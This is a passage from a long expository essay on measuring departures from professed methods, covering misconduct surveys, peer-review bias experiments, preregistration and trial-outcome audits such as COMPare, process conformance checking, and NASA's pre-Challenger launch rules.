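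Fiedler and Schwarz are more convincing about scientists' guesses about their colleagues. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate the share of all hypothesis tests affected by each practice, which should be much smaller than the share of scientists who have ever used it. The students' estimates were almost the same as the shares of American scientists who had admitted to each practice. The students were probably reporting how familiar each practice sounded, and the Americans may have done the same when they guessed about their colleagues.

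The Dutch survey dealt with some of these problems. Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked researchers in every field about only the previous three years, and counted a practice as frequent if they scored it 5 or more on a seven-point scale from never to always. Of the 6,813 who completed the questionnaire, 51.3% frequently engaged in at least one of 11 practices. But the list included poor supervision of junior colleagues and inadequate note-taking, so the total covers neglect as well as distortion. Two items are more relevant to contrary results: 17.5% frequently did not submit valid negative studies for publication, and 17.0% frequently said too little about their studies' flaws.

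To ask about fabrication and falsification, the Dutch team used a randomised response technique, which protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. In a typical version, each respondent secretly rolls a die and must answer "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and honestly on any other roll. If a share π of respondents are guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π. If 19.5% of the answers are "yes", researchers can infer that π is about 4.3% without knowing which "yes" answers are admissions.

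The Dutch estimates, 4.3% for fabrication and 4.2% for falsification, were well above what the American psychologists admitted, although the Dutch question covered a shorter period. People may have been more honest because the random element meant that a "yes" was not a clear admission. But the technique also magnifies mistakes. In the version with the die, if an extra 2% of respondents say "yes" because they misread the instructions, the estimate rises by three percentage points.

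Researchers who thought that reviewers would detect misconduct were less likely to report committing any, with an odds ratio of 0.62. Support for scientific norms had a weaker association, with an odds ratio of 0.79 and a confidence interval that reached 1.00, the value for no association. Supporting the norms may therefore restrain researchers less than expecting to be caught. The survey measured everything at one time, so the influence could also run the other way. For example, researchers who have got away with misconduct may conclude that reviewers miss it.

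A larger survey, published in October 2022, asked about 45,000 academics in Europe and 2,300 in the United States about eight practices. According to The Publication Plan's *Questionable research practices* (2023), such practices were still common and attitudes to research integrity differed between the two regions. Schalin (2025), in *The Scientific Mind*, reported on a new version of a 1988 survey of members of Sigma Xi, a scientific honour society. The new version covers ethical problems and finds changing attitudes, but it mainly surveys opinion and does not supersede the Dutch figures. In 229 survey and interview studies published between 2016 and 2025, researchers concentrated on severe violations and captured routine ones poorly, which is unfortunate because routine departures appear to be far more common.

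### The same manuscript with different results

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the American psychologist Michael Mahoney used an experiment rather than self-reports to test how reviewers treat unwelcome results. Some psychologists argued at the time that rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists strongly denied. Mahoney invited 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal to referee a short manuscript describing a fictitious experiment on the question, and 67 did so.

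He randomly assigned each reviewer one of five versions of the manuscript, all with the same introduction and method. One version had favourable results. He made the second unfavourable by swapping the labels and data of two curves, so that children who had received rewards did worse instead of better. The third had no results, and the other two had ambiguous results with opposite interpretations. He asked all the reviewers to apply the journal's published criteria. The ratings below run from 0 to 6.

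| Version | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unfavourable results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Mahoney had also overlooked an error in the manuscript, which said that eight children were divided into groups of three. Of the reviewers who saw favourable results, 25% noticed the error, compared with 71% of those who saw unfavourable ones. Given the number of reviews, these percentages correspond to three of 12 reviewers and ten of 14.

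This behaviour is partly defensible, because if many earlier experiments had found that rewards do no harm, a contrary result makes a hidden flaw in the new experiment more probable, and a reviewer is right to look harder. But this does not justify giving the same reported method a lower mark, or excuse the reviewers who missed an obvious error because they liked the conclusion. They had in effect told the editor that they had assessed the method against the journal's criteria. A journal that rejects contrary results on such grounds also makes the earlier experiments look more unanimous than they were.

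The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The difference in ratings of method was only just significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 3.8 points, and an overall comparison of the five groups on that rating was not significant. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their association with the journal, and he did not run the experiment on critics of behaviourism. If they had also preferred the favourable version, theoretical loyalty could not explain the preference. Ambiguous results fared even worse than unfavourable ones, so reviewers seem to have disliked inconclusive data as well as unwelcome results.

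They also disagreed with each other much more than they realised. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, they predicted their ratings of method would score 0.69, but the actual figure was 0.03.

Later experiments also found bias among reviewers, but in favour of positive results rather than a theory the reviewer held. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial by Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a paper that reported either a benefit or no difference. Reviewers more often recommended the positive version, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later preregistered experiment on psychologists, which found that reviewers prefer significant results, but not by a huge margin. It adds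 that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects. Mahoney was therefore probably right about the direction of the bias but overestimated its size.

### Scientists and clergymen

Mahoney also compared scientists with people who have no professional commitment to testing hypotheses. Mahoney and DeMonbreun (1977), in *Psychology of the scientist*, gave 30 scientists with doctorates and 15 conservative Protestant ministers a problem-solving task based on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In Wason's puzzle, the experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and the player proposes other triples to work out the rule.

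A player trying to guess a rule about three numbers might suspect "even numbers in order", try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. He could keep trying similar examples indefinitely without discovering that the actual rule is any three numbers in ascending order. If he tried 1, 2, 3, which his hypothesis forbids, he would learn at once that he was wrong. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, which reviews such studies, notes that most people prefer to test examples that fit their hypothesis.

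The scientists did not reason significantly better than the ministers. The ministers waited longer before speculating and tried more experiments for each hypothesis. Mahoney described the outcome more strongly in *Publication Prejudices*, writing that the ministers used disconfirmatory logic almost twice as often as the scientists.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. If about half of each group used a certain strategy, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups of 30 and 15 would be about plus or minus 31 percentage points. The result is compatible with scientists being considerably better or considerably worse at the task than ministers, though it counts against the idea that scientific training makes people vastly better at such puzzles. But the ministers may also have been unusual, since clergymen who agree to take a reasoning test are perhaps more patient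 than most.

It is sometimes reasonable to prefer tests that one expects to succeed. Suppose the rule in Wason's puzzle had been "numbers rising by two". A player who believed it was "even numbers in order" and tried 8, 10, 14, expecting a "yes", would have heard "no" and learned that he was wrong. Such tests don't reveal the error in the actual puzzle because the true rule is broader than most people's first guess. A scientist can therefore meet Popper's demand with a test that he expects his theory to pass, as long as the theory could fail it.

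### Responses to anomalous data

An experiment with two or three versions of a result captures only a few of the ways people respond to it. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) sorts examples from the history of science and research on education into seven kinds of response. *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) mostly supported the list but added an eighth response, professed uncertainty. The example of uncertainty below is invented.

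| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Luis Alvarez had argued from iridium in rock that a meteor or comet caused a mass extinction. Palaeontologists held a conference on such extinctions, with him present, and never mentioned iridium |
| Reject the data | Students who thought a bulb uses up current saw equal readings on both sides of it and said that the apparatus was broken |
| Profess uncertainty | A chemist says she cannot tell whether an odd reading is real |
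| Exclude the data from the theory's domain | For decades, theorists could treat the jittering of particles in liquid (Brownian motion) as another field's problem |
| Hold the data in abeyance | A student who rejected quantum mechanics wrote "I'll tell you in 20 years" |
| Reinterpret the data | Some of Alvarez's critics accepted the iridium but suggested that it had seeped down from limestone above |
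| Change the theory at the edges | An opponent of Galileo conceded that the Moon has mountains but placed them inside a perfect crystal sphere |
| Change the theory | Leading chemists who believed in phlogiston went over one by one to Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

Only the last response gives up the theory, but not all of the other seven are evasions. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller as saying that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. The critics who blamed limestone offered a testable explanation, which Popper allowed. The crystal sphere was perfectly transparent, so it protected the theory without exposing it to any new test. Whether a response breaks a professed method depends on details like these, which the categories leave out.

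Chinn and Brewer collected examples instead of sampling decisions, so their list also does not show how common each response is. Historians would have trouble counting the responses anyway, because scientists may publish their reasons for rejecting a result but leave no record when they ignore one. The conference on extinctions is therefore useful evidence, because Alvarez was there to notice the silence.

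People also do not always know which response they are making. One student read about data designed to contradict the meteor theory, wrote that it "further proves the meteor impact theory", and then raised his confidence in the theory. If asked later whether he changes his mind when the evidence goes against him, he could sincerely have said that this evidence had not gone against him.

### Distance from decisions at work

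Answers also depend on the form of the question. When John and her co-authors gave 133 people at a conference a list of 25 questionable practices, those who could only answer yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose between never, once or twice, occasionally and frequently admitted to 6.0. People who had done something once apparently felt they could answer "no". Comparisons between groups who answered identical questions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

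Nonresponse is a larger problem. The response rate was 21.2% at the Dutch institutions where the researchers could calculate it. If the 51.3% figure held for respondents there, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 11% to 90%, depending on what the nonrespondents had done. Both extremes are very unlikely, but protecting people's identity does not narrow the range.

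Researchers can observe directly what people do in laboratory tasks, but the decisions are unlike those in research. Schunn and Klahr (2000) point out that participants in a typical discovery task need a single insight and about half an hour, whereas scientists work on a problem for years and succeed much less often. Participants in Wason's number-triple puzzle also usually work alone, with no colleagues to object to their conclusions as Dunbar's biologists did. But they have no grant or reputation at stake, so a scientist might behave worse when defending his life's work than when solving the puzzle.

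Mahoney's study comes closer to testing real decisions because the reviewers thought they were making one. Of the 57 who answered a questionnaire afterwards, only four had been somewhat suspicious, and one reviewer had calculated an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. Experimenters can seldom use such deception to study decisions with serious consequences. They could not, for instance, give an airline a fictitious safety report to see whether it grounds its fleet.

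Even if every respondent answered honestly, a survey could not show what happened in a particular case. If 35% of psychologists have at some time reported an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, a reader still cannot tell whether a given paper does so. To find out, the reader needs a record of the researchers' predictions, dated before the result.

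## Registered plans and event logs compared with what was done

Public registries now hold dated predictions of this kind for many studies. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry of medical trials, opened in 2000. In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors began to consider papers only if the trial had been registered before it started, and thousands of journals now claim to follow that policy. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s and call it preregistration. They deposit their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analyses in a public registry before anyone sees the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper without needing the researchers' notebooks. Many companies and hospitals also use software that logs each step of a process, and computer scientists have developed ways to compare these logs with the prescribed sequence.

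### Coding a plan against a report

Researchers who compare a plan with a publication work roughly as follows:

1. They fix the version in force, normally the last one dated before the study began.
2. They extract each commitment from it, such as the sample size, the main outcome and the statistical test.
3. They look for each commitment in the paper and its appendices, and list anything in the paper that the plan did not mention.
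4. They code each commitment as kept, as a disclosed departure or as a silent departure.
5. A second coder repeats the work independently. The two report how far they agreed and settle their differences by discussion.

The following table applies this to an invented trial of a painkiller.

| Registered plan | Published paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 120 patients | Reports 120 patients | Kept |
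| Main outcome is pain after 12 weeks | Main outcome is pain after 6 weeks, with no comment | Silent departure |
| Exclude patients who take opioids | Includes three such patients and explains the mistake | Disclosed departure |
| Adjust for relevant patient characteristics | Adjusts for age and sex | Cannot tell |

The last commitment is too vague to code. The researchers may have chosen age and sex at the start, or tried several adjustments and kept the one that gave the best result.

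Whether a coder finds a discrepancy can depend on which version of the registry entry they use. Suppose the painkiller trial began in January 2013, and the researchers changed the entry from 12 weeks to 6 in November 2014, shortly before publishing. A coder who uses the latest entry will find no discrepancy, while one who uses the January 2013 entry will find that the researchers revised the rule during the trial and did not tell readers of the paper. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of its entries.

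Simple percentages of agreement flatter the coders if one code is much more common than the others. Many researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If both coders mark 80% of commitments as kept and the rest as departures, chance alone produces agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Actual agreement on 90% then gives a kappa of 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. As with the cockpit observers, high agreement can't rule out a mistake in the coding rules themselves.

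### The COMPare project

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, reporting guidelines that ask authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to explain any change made after the trial began. To identify these outcomes, the team used a protocol from before the trial began or, if there was none, the last registry entry from before that date. One researcher coded each trial, a second checked the coding, and a senior academic then repeated it in full. The team counted any declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it.

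| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
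| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The team found at least one breach of CONSORT in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). A single missing secondary outcome counted as a breach, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Primary outcomes matter more because conclusions about a treatment usually depend on them, and 13 trials (19%) left out at least one altogether. Trialists had specified 818 secondary outcomes in advance and reported 451 of them. They also added outcomes, declaring only 14% of these as new and leaving 365 undeclared.

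The trials had about 12 secondary outcomes each on average. If a drug does nothing and researchers test 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Readers can allow for this if they know that there were 12 tests, but not if they see only six original outcomes and five undeclared new ones, because they don't know how many outcomes the researchers had to choose from.

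Comparisons between the journals are unreliable. The *BMJ*'s 25%, for example, is one primary outcome out of four. Trial reports in the *New England Journal* did well on primary outcomes but left out more than half of the secondary ones, perhaps partly because about 18 had been specified per trial, compared with nine in *The Lancet*.

Goldacre and his co-authors knew of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they coded, an error rate of 0.26%. This rate counts only mistakes that somebody pointed out and the team accepted, so the true rate is probably higher. They also departed from their own protocol by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and they identified both in their paper.

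### How editors and researchers replied

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without speculating about motives. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print the letters it accepted. Only the *BMJ* formally corrected any outcomes, and it did so for one trial.

Several editors disputed the standard. The *New England Journal* told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on the list of endorsers. If it never promised to enforce the guidelines, it broke no promise, but readers who saw the list would have assumed that it had promised to. Its editors also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registry entry, though this had taken the team between one and seven hours for each trial.

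Both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said that they lacked the space to report every outcome, yet the papers they published included 53 and 63 undeclared new outcomes respectively. The editors of *Annals* wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that investigators often have good reasons to change a trial. They were right about the reasons, but CONSORT allows such changes as long as authors declare them.

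Twenty teams of trial researchers replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed these replies and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. The analysts were a party to the dispute, and some of the replies have more merit than this verdict implies.

One research team departed from its plan by splitting length of hospital stay into two outcomes, one for survivors and one for patients who died. The team explained that a treatment that kills patients quickly would otherwise appear to shorten their stay. This is a good reason, but the team gave it only after the COMPare letter, and its paper had not mentioned the change.

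Researchers on a blood pressure trial called PATHWAY-2 replied that they had specified all their outcomes before unblinding the data, when they did not yet know which patients had received which drug. This protected against bias because it made it hard to pick outcomes that favoured a drug. Under CONSORT, however, the relevant date is the start of the trial. The COMPare team also found that the registry listed different outcomes in February and July 2015 and that neither set matched the June 2015 protocol, so a reader would have had trouble working out which plan was in force.

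A third team objected to counting the same measure at several time points as several outcomes. COMPare had counted 21 undeclared outcomes in their *BMJ* trial, all of them scores for depression and anxiety at different months. These scores came from two questionnaires and do not represent 21 separate decisions, although researchers can still choose which time points to report, and a drug may look better at six months than at twelve. This trial accounts for most of the 25 undeclared outcomes that COMPare counted in the *BMJ*, so the journal's average mainly reflects a disputed coding rule.

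### How common discrepancies are in medicine

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 articles that compared registrations with publications, nearly all of them in medicine. It estimates that, on average, 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome (95% confidence intervals). The prediction intervals, which indicate where the result of the next such article would probably fall, are much wider, at 10% to 68% for primary outcomes and 13% to 95% for secondary ones. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular specialty or journal.

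The reviewers wanted to estimate how often researchers departed from their preregistered plans without disclosing it, but could not. Of the 89 articles, 57 did not report how many studies had disclosed their discrepancies, and 35 did not report which version of the registry entry they had used. The percentages therefore combine disclosed and undisclosed departures. Articles that used the most recent version may have found fewer primary outcome discrepancies than those that used the original, which would be expected if researchers update their entries to match what they did. The difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.32 to 1.07).

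The search for articles ended in December 2019. A more recent study, Thiele and Hirschfeld's *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* (2023), started with 376 registered studies that recruited in Germany. They found published articles for only 115, and discrepancies in 26% of the studies they checked. Some of the studies without articles may still have been running. But researchers can also leave a study unpublished because they dislike its result. This hides more than switching an outcome does, and comparing plans with papers cannot detect it.

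A discrepancy does not prove that anyone chose the more flattering result. Goldacre and his co-authors cite a 2015 systematic review that included eight studies of this question. Outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials, and the reviewers thought that was an underestimate because they often lacked the unreported outcomes.

In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies between the registration and the published paper. *Discrepancy review* describes an attempt to go further by assigning one peer reviewer to look for them.

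### Preregistered studies in psychology

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the 23 articles that received a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans in total. The badge showed that a plan existed, but nobody at the journal had reviewed the plans.

Two raters compared each plan with its article on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding participants, procedure and analysis. They searched the main text, notes, supplementary material and disclosure form before calling a departure undisclosed. If an article disclosed only one of two unplanned exclusion rules, they still counted the departure on that point as undisclosed.

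Of the 27 studies they could assess, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) contained at least one silent departure. The problems were concentrated in three areas:

| Item | Studies with all departures disclosed | Studies with a silent departure |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion rules | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 |

Some departures were trivial. One research team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and reported the error. Others could easily affect a result. For example, researchers who can decide afterwards which participants to exclude can often make a result that narrowly missed statistical significance significant. Claesen and her co-authors did not assess how the departures affected results, and they stressed that their data are not evidence of deliberate concealment.

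The Belgian team asked all the corresponding authors to check the coding, and changed 14 of 162 assessments (9%) as a result. Eleven of these changes cleared a study of a silent departure. The correction rate was much higher than COMPare's 0.26%, probably because the Belgian team invited corrections from everyone. Authors and raters still disagreed about eight items. Some authors thought a difference of a few participants was too small to count. Others said they had removed duplicate internet addresses, as everyone does, and had not thought it worth mentioning in both documents. Several had changed their analyses because the journal's reviewers asked them to.

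The sample was small and came from the early days of preregistration, so later studies might have done better. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 studies with a more detailed protocol and again found frequent undisclosed departures, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. They found no improvement over time. A smaller study of gambling research, cited by Claesen and colleagues, found that plans became more specific and were followed more closely between 2017 and 2020, but 65% of the studies it examined still had undisclosed departures. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting such departures, also describes perfectly followed plans as the exception in psychology.

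It is unclear whether preregistration changes what psychologists find. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration. The preregistered studies were larger, averaging 960 participants against 537, but were no less likely to report significant results. The estimated coefficient was 0.01, with a 99% interval from −0.56 to 0.59, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

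*Preregistration in practice* cites three other comparisons that did find a difference. In one, the share of positive results was 44% in registered reports and 96% in ordinary papers. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever the result. This removes much of the motive to depart from the plan without saying so, and makes such departures easier to catch. Van den Akker and his co-authors planned to leave registered reports out of their sample, which may explain why they found less of a difference. The 44% figure doesn't separate the effect of early review from that of guaranteed publication.

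### Why vague plans look compliant

Claesen and her colleagues excluded seven of the 38 plans because they lacked basic details, such as a statistical model or a planned sample size. For the remaining plans, they recorded no departure whenever there was reasonable doubt. One team registered a list of possible predictors for a regression without saying which would go into the final model, then reported a particular model. The raters coded this as no departure because the model was compatible with the plan, although many other models would have been too. In the gambling study, the coders could not determine adherence for 40.6% of their scores because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, contained too little information.

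A simple count of departures therefore rewards researchers who promise little. Outsiders who score AI companies' safety commitments have the same difficulty. One solution is to score the plan's precision as well as its fulfilment, as van den Akker and colleagues proposed in *The effectiveness of preregistration*, the plan they registered for their own project. They divide a study into five parts: two variables, the data collection, the statistical model and the criteria for drawing a conclusion. Part i receives a strictness score sᵢ of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how completely the plan fixes what the researchers will do. If sᵢ is above zero, the part also receives a consistency score kᵢ, which is 1 if the paper matches the plan and 0 if it does not. The total is

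effectiveness = Σ sᵢkᵢ,

with a maximum of 10.

A laboratory that specified all five parts exactly but silently changed its statistical model would score 8 out of 10. A second laboratory would score 0 if it described all five parts so loosely that nothing could count as a departure. Counting silent departures instead would rank the second laboratory higher, because it would have none and the first would have one.

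The score still doesn't account for registered hypotheses that go unreported, because the coders choose a hypothesis that appears in both the plan and the paper. If researchers registered three hypotheses and reported only the one their data supported, that one could still get the highest score. The team left this problem to a separate project on selective reporting.

The 2024 study found that plans written on more comprehensive templates were usually more precise. This may be partly because careful researchers choose longer forms, but including a question about the stopping rule at least makes researchers less likely to forget to specify one.

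### Departures that improve a test

The three codes (kept, disclosed and silent) do not show whether a departure was a good idea. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* that some departures make a test more severe or its conclusion more valid, while others make the test less severe. A test is more severe the more likely a false prediction is to fail it.

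Researchers can lower the risk of a false positive by departing from their plan. For example, they might plan to compare 20 patients with 80 healthy volunteers using Student's t-test, which assumes that scores vary equally in both groups, and then find that the patients' scores have twice the standard deviation of the volunteers'. If the groups' true means are equal, the planned test will show a significant difference about 18% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Switching to Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variation, keeps the rate close to 5%.

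Other departures have the opposite effect. If researchers measure five independent outcomes and report whichever one is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. One way to judge a change is to ask whether the reason for it would have applied equally if the result had gone the other way. The patients' scores would have varied more whichever group had the higher average, but researchers who drop a planned outcome because it wasn't significant would have kept it if it had been.

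A good reason for changing a planned test can still hide a selective decision, because researchers may examine the variances only when the planned test gives an unfavourable result. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that preregistration does not help readers to evaluate severity when deviations are allowed. A reader can calculate the error rate of a fixed plan, but if the researchers were free to change the test after seeing the data, the reader would also need to know what they would have done if the data had been different.

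Rubin's objection is a strong argument that readers can't put an exact figure on the severity of an amended test, but a much weaker argument against registering plans. A reader who knows the original test, the new one and the reason for the change can ask for both results, and will learn a good deal if they differ. Researchers can also avoid much of the problem by registering the rule for changing the test, or by planning to use Welch's test from the start.

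Rubin also denies that preregistration helps in this way within Popper's philosophy. Lakens and his colleagues claim it does, and the blog post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) agrees with them that preregistration needs a basis in the philosophy of science. For Popper, a test is severe if the predicted result would be improbable without the theory, and one can sometimes judge this without knowing when the researcher thought of the prediction. But a registry entry is good evidence of whether scientists met his other demand, that they state beforehand what would refute their theories.

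*Multi-Stage Registration* describes an invented researcher who reports all his deviations from his preregistered plan and says he decided to collect more data and remove some of it before running any analysis. Readers have only his word for the timing, because an ordinary preregistration is dated once, at the start. If he had registered each change when he made it, they could check whether it came before the result.

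### Conformance checking

Study plans are written in prose, so people have to interpret them. Where an organisation prescribes a fixed sequence of steps and its software logs each one, a program can compute how well the log fits a formal model of the prescribed process. This is called conformance checking. The computer scientists Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst developed a widely known method for it, token replay, in the 2000s.

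For example, a company might have to evaluate a product, review the evaluation, sign off and release the product, in that order. A Petri net can model this procedure as a diagram of steps and places that can hold tokens, with one place before each step and one after the last. A step can happen when there is a token in the place before it. When it happens, it consumes that token and produces one in the next place.

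The program puts a token in the first place, replays the logged steps one at a time, and consumes the token in the last place at the end. If a step occurs when its token is absent, the program supplies the missing token and carries on. It then calculates

fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p),

where m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining at the end and p the number produced. The token at the start counts as produced and the one at the end as consumed, but the program does not count the missing tokens it supplies as produced. If all four steps occur in order, c = p = 5, nothing is missing or left over, and fitness is 1.

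If the company skips the review, the token that evaluation puts in the place before review stays there, so r = 1. Sign-off requires a token that only the review produces, so m = 1. Only three steps took place, so c = p = 4, and fitness is ½(1 − ¼) + ½(1 − ¼) = 0.75.

If the company instead does all four steps but releases the product before sign-off, the release lacks its token, so again m = 1. The late sign-off produces a token that no step uses, so r = 1. With four steps in the log, c = p = 5, and fitness is 0.80.

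| Logged sequence | m | r | c | p | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, review, sign off, release | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Evaluate, sign off, release | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Evaluate, review, release, sign off | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Release, evaluate, review, sign off | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 |

Releasing before sign-off may well be more serious than skipping the review, because customers receive a product that nobody has authorised, yet it scores higher. In the last row, which is worse still, the company releases the product first and carries out every check afterwards, and fitness is again 0.80. The formula measures how many tokens are out of place and does not account for the purpose of any step, so a manager who reads fitness as a measure of safety will be misled.

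Skipping a step lowers fitness less when the procedure is longer. Skipping one step in a sequence of n gives a fitness of 1 − 1/n, so a company that omits the only safety review in a 20-step process scores 0.95. Adding up tokens over many releases also reduces the effect of a skipped step on the score. If a company follows the four steps correctly 99 times and skips the review once, its overall fitness is about 0.998.

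A later method, called alignment, finds the permitted sequence closest to the log and matches the two step by step. In the simplest version, each step that appears in only one of them adds one penalty point. Skipping the review adds one point. Releasing before sign-off adds two, because the release appears too early in the log and is missing where the model requires it. The program divides the total penalty by what it would be if no steps matched, which is seven points for the first log and eight for the second, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives fitness values of 0.86 and 0.75, so the early release now has the lower score.

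This ranking looks more sensible, but only by luck. Signing off before the review also carries a two-point penalty, and so does releasing before all three checks. Analysts can penalise particular steps more heavily, but somebody then has to decide how much worse an unauthorised release is than a missing review, and that can't be determined from the log. An alignment's list of the steps that people skipped or did in the wrong order is more useful than its score, because a manager can judge each one separately.

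Vague rules cause the same problem here as in psychology. If the model allows any step at any time, every log has a fitness of 1. Analysts therefore also calculate precision, which falls when a model permits much more than people actually do.

### What event logs leave out

An event log usually records that someone marked a step as complete. A reviewer who approves a report within ten seconds of opening it may leave the same entry as one who spent a week on it. A program checking the Danish surgical teams' records, for example, would have calculated much better conformance than the video showed.

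The times in a log can also be wrong. If a manager approves a release by telephone on Friday, the product ships over the weekend, and the manager enters the approval on Monday, the log will wrongly show that the product shipped before sign-off. When staff enter several steps together at the end of a shift, the log does not show the order in which the steps happened. Steps that people take outside the software, such as an engineer's spoken objection to the release, appear only if someone enters them.

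Logs seldom include reasons either. A skipped review may be an oversight, or managers may have granted a waiver because the product had barely changed. Analysts can add a permitted route for waivers to the model so that the program does not count waived reviews as breaches. A company that waived the review every time would then have a fitness of 1.

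## Accident investigations: Challenger and Boeing

After a fatal accident, investigators can go beyond the logs by recovering the wreckage, demanding internal memos and questioning witnesses under oath.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the joint's history back to the early 1970s and published long extracts from the testimony of the people who approved the launch.

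### NASA's launch rules before 1986

Each flight went through four levels of certification, from Level IV up to Level I. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, certified them in writing at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres, including the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, reviewed their own hardware at Level III. The programme manager in Houston reviewed everything at Level II, and a senior official from NASA headquarters chaired the final flight readiness review at Level I, about two weeks before launch.

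Engineers rated each component by the worst result its failure could have. Criticality 1 meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant that the component had a backup, and that the same result could follow if both failed. NASA required nearly every system to be fail-safe, meaning it could lose a part and still finish the mission safely. A Criticality 1 component did not meet this requirement, so it needed a waiver to fly.

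Marshall's rules also made any unresolved problem with a component rated 1, 1R, 2 or 2R a launch constraint, which barred a launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Project offices had to report launch constraints to Level II.

The system allowed exceptions if someone justified and recorded them. A waiver was therefore a disclosed departure from procedure, at least inside NASA, provided people at higher levels heard of it.

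### How damage became acceptable

The booster's segments were joined at the launch site, and Thiokol sealed these field joints with two rubber O-rings. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rings, and the second ring was a backup. In a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the second ring without a proper seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Ray also wrote two protest memos, which his branch chief signed, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

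NASA nevertheless rated the joint Criticality 1R in 1980, although according to the same entry nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the booster had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. More tests led Marshall to change the rating to Criticality 1 in December 1982. NASA approved the waiver this required on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this.

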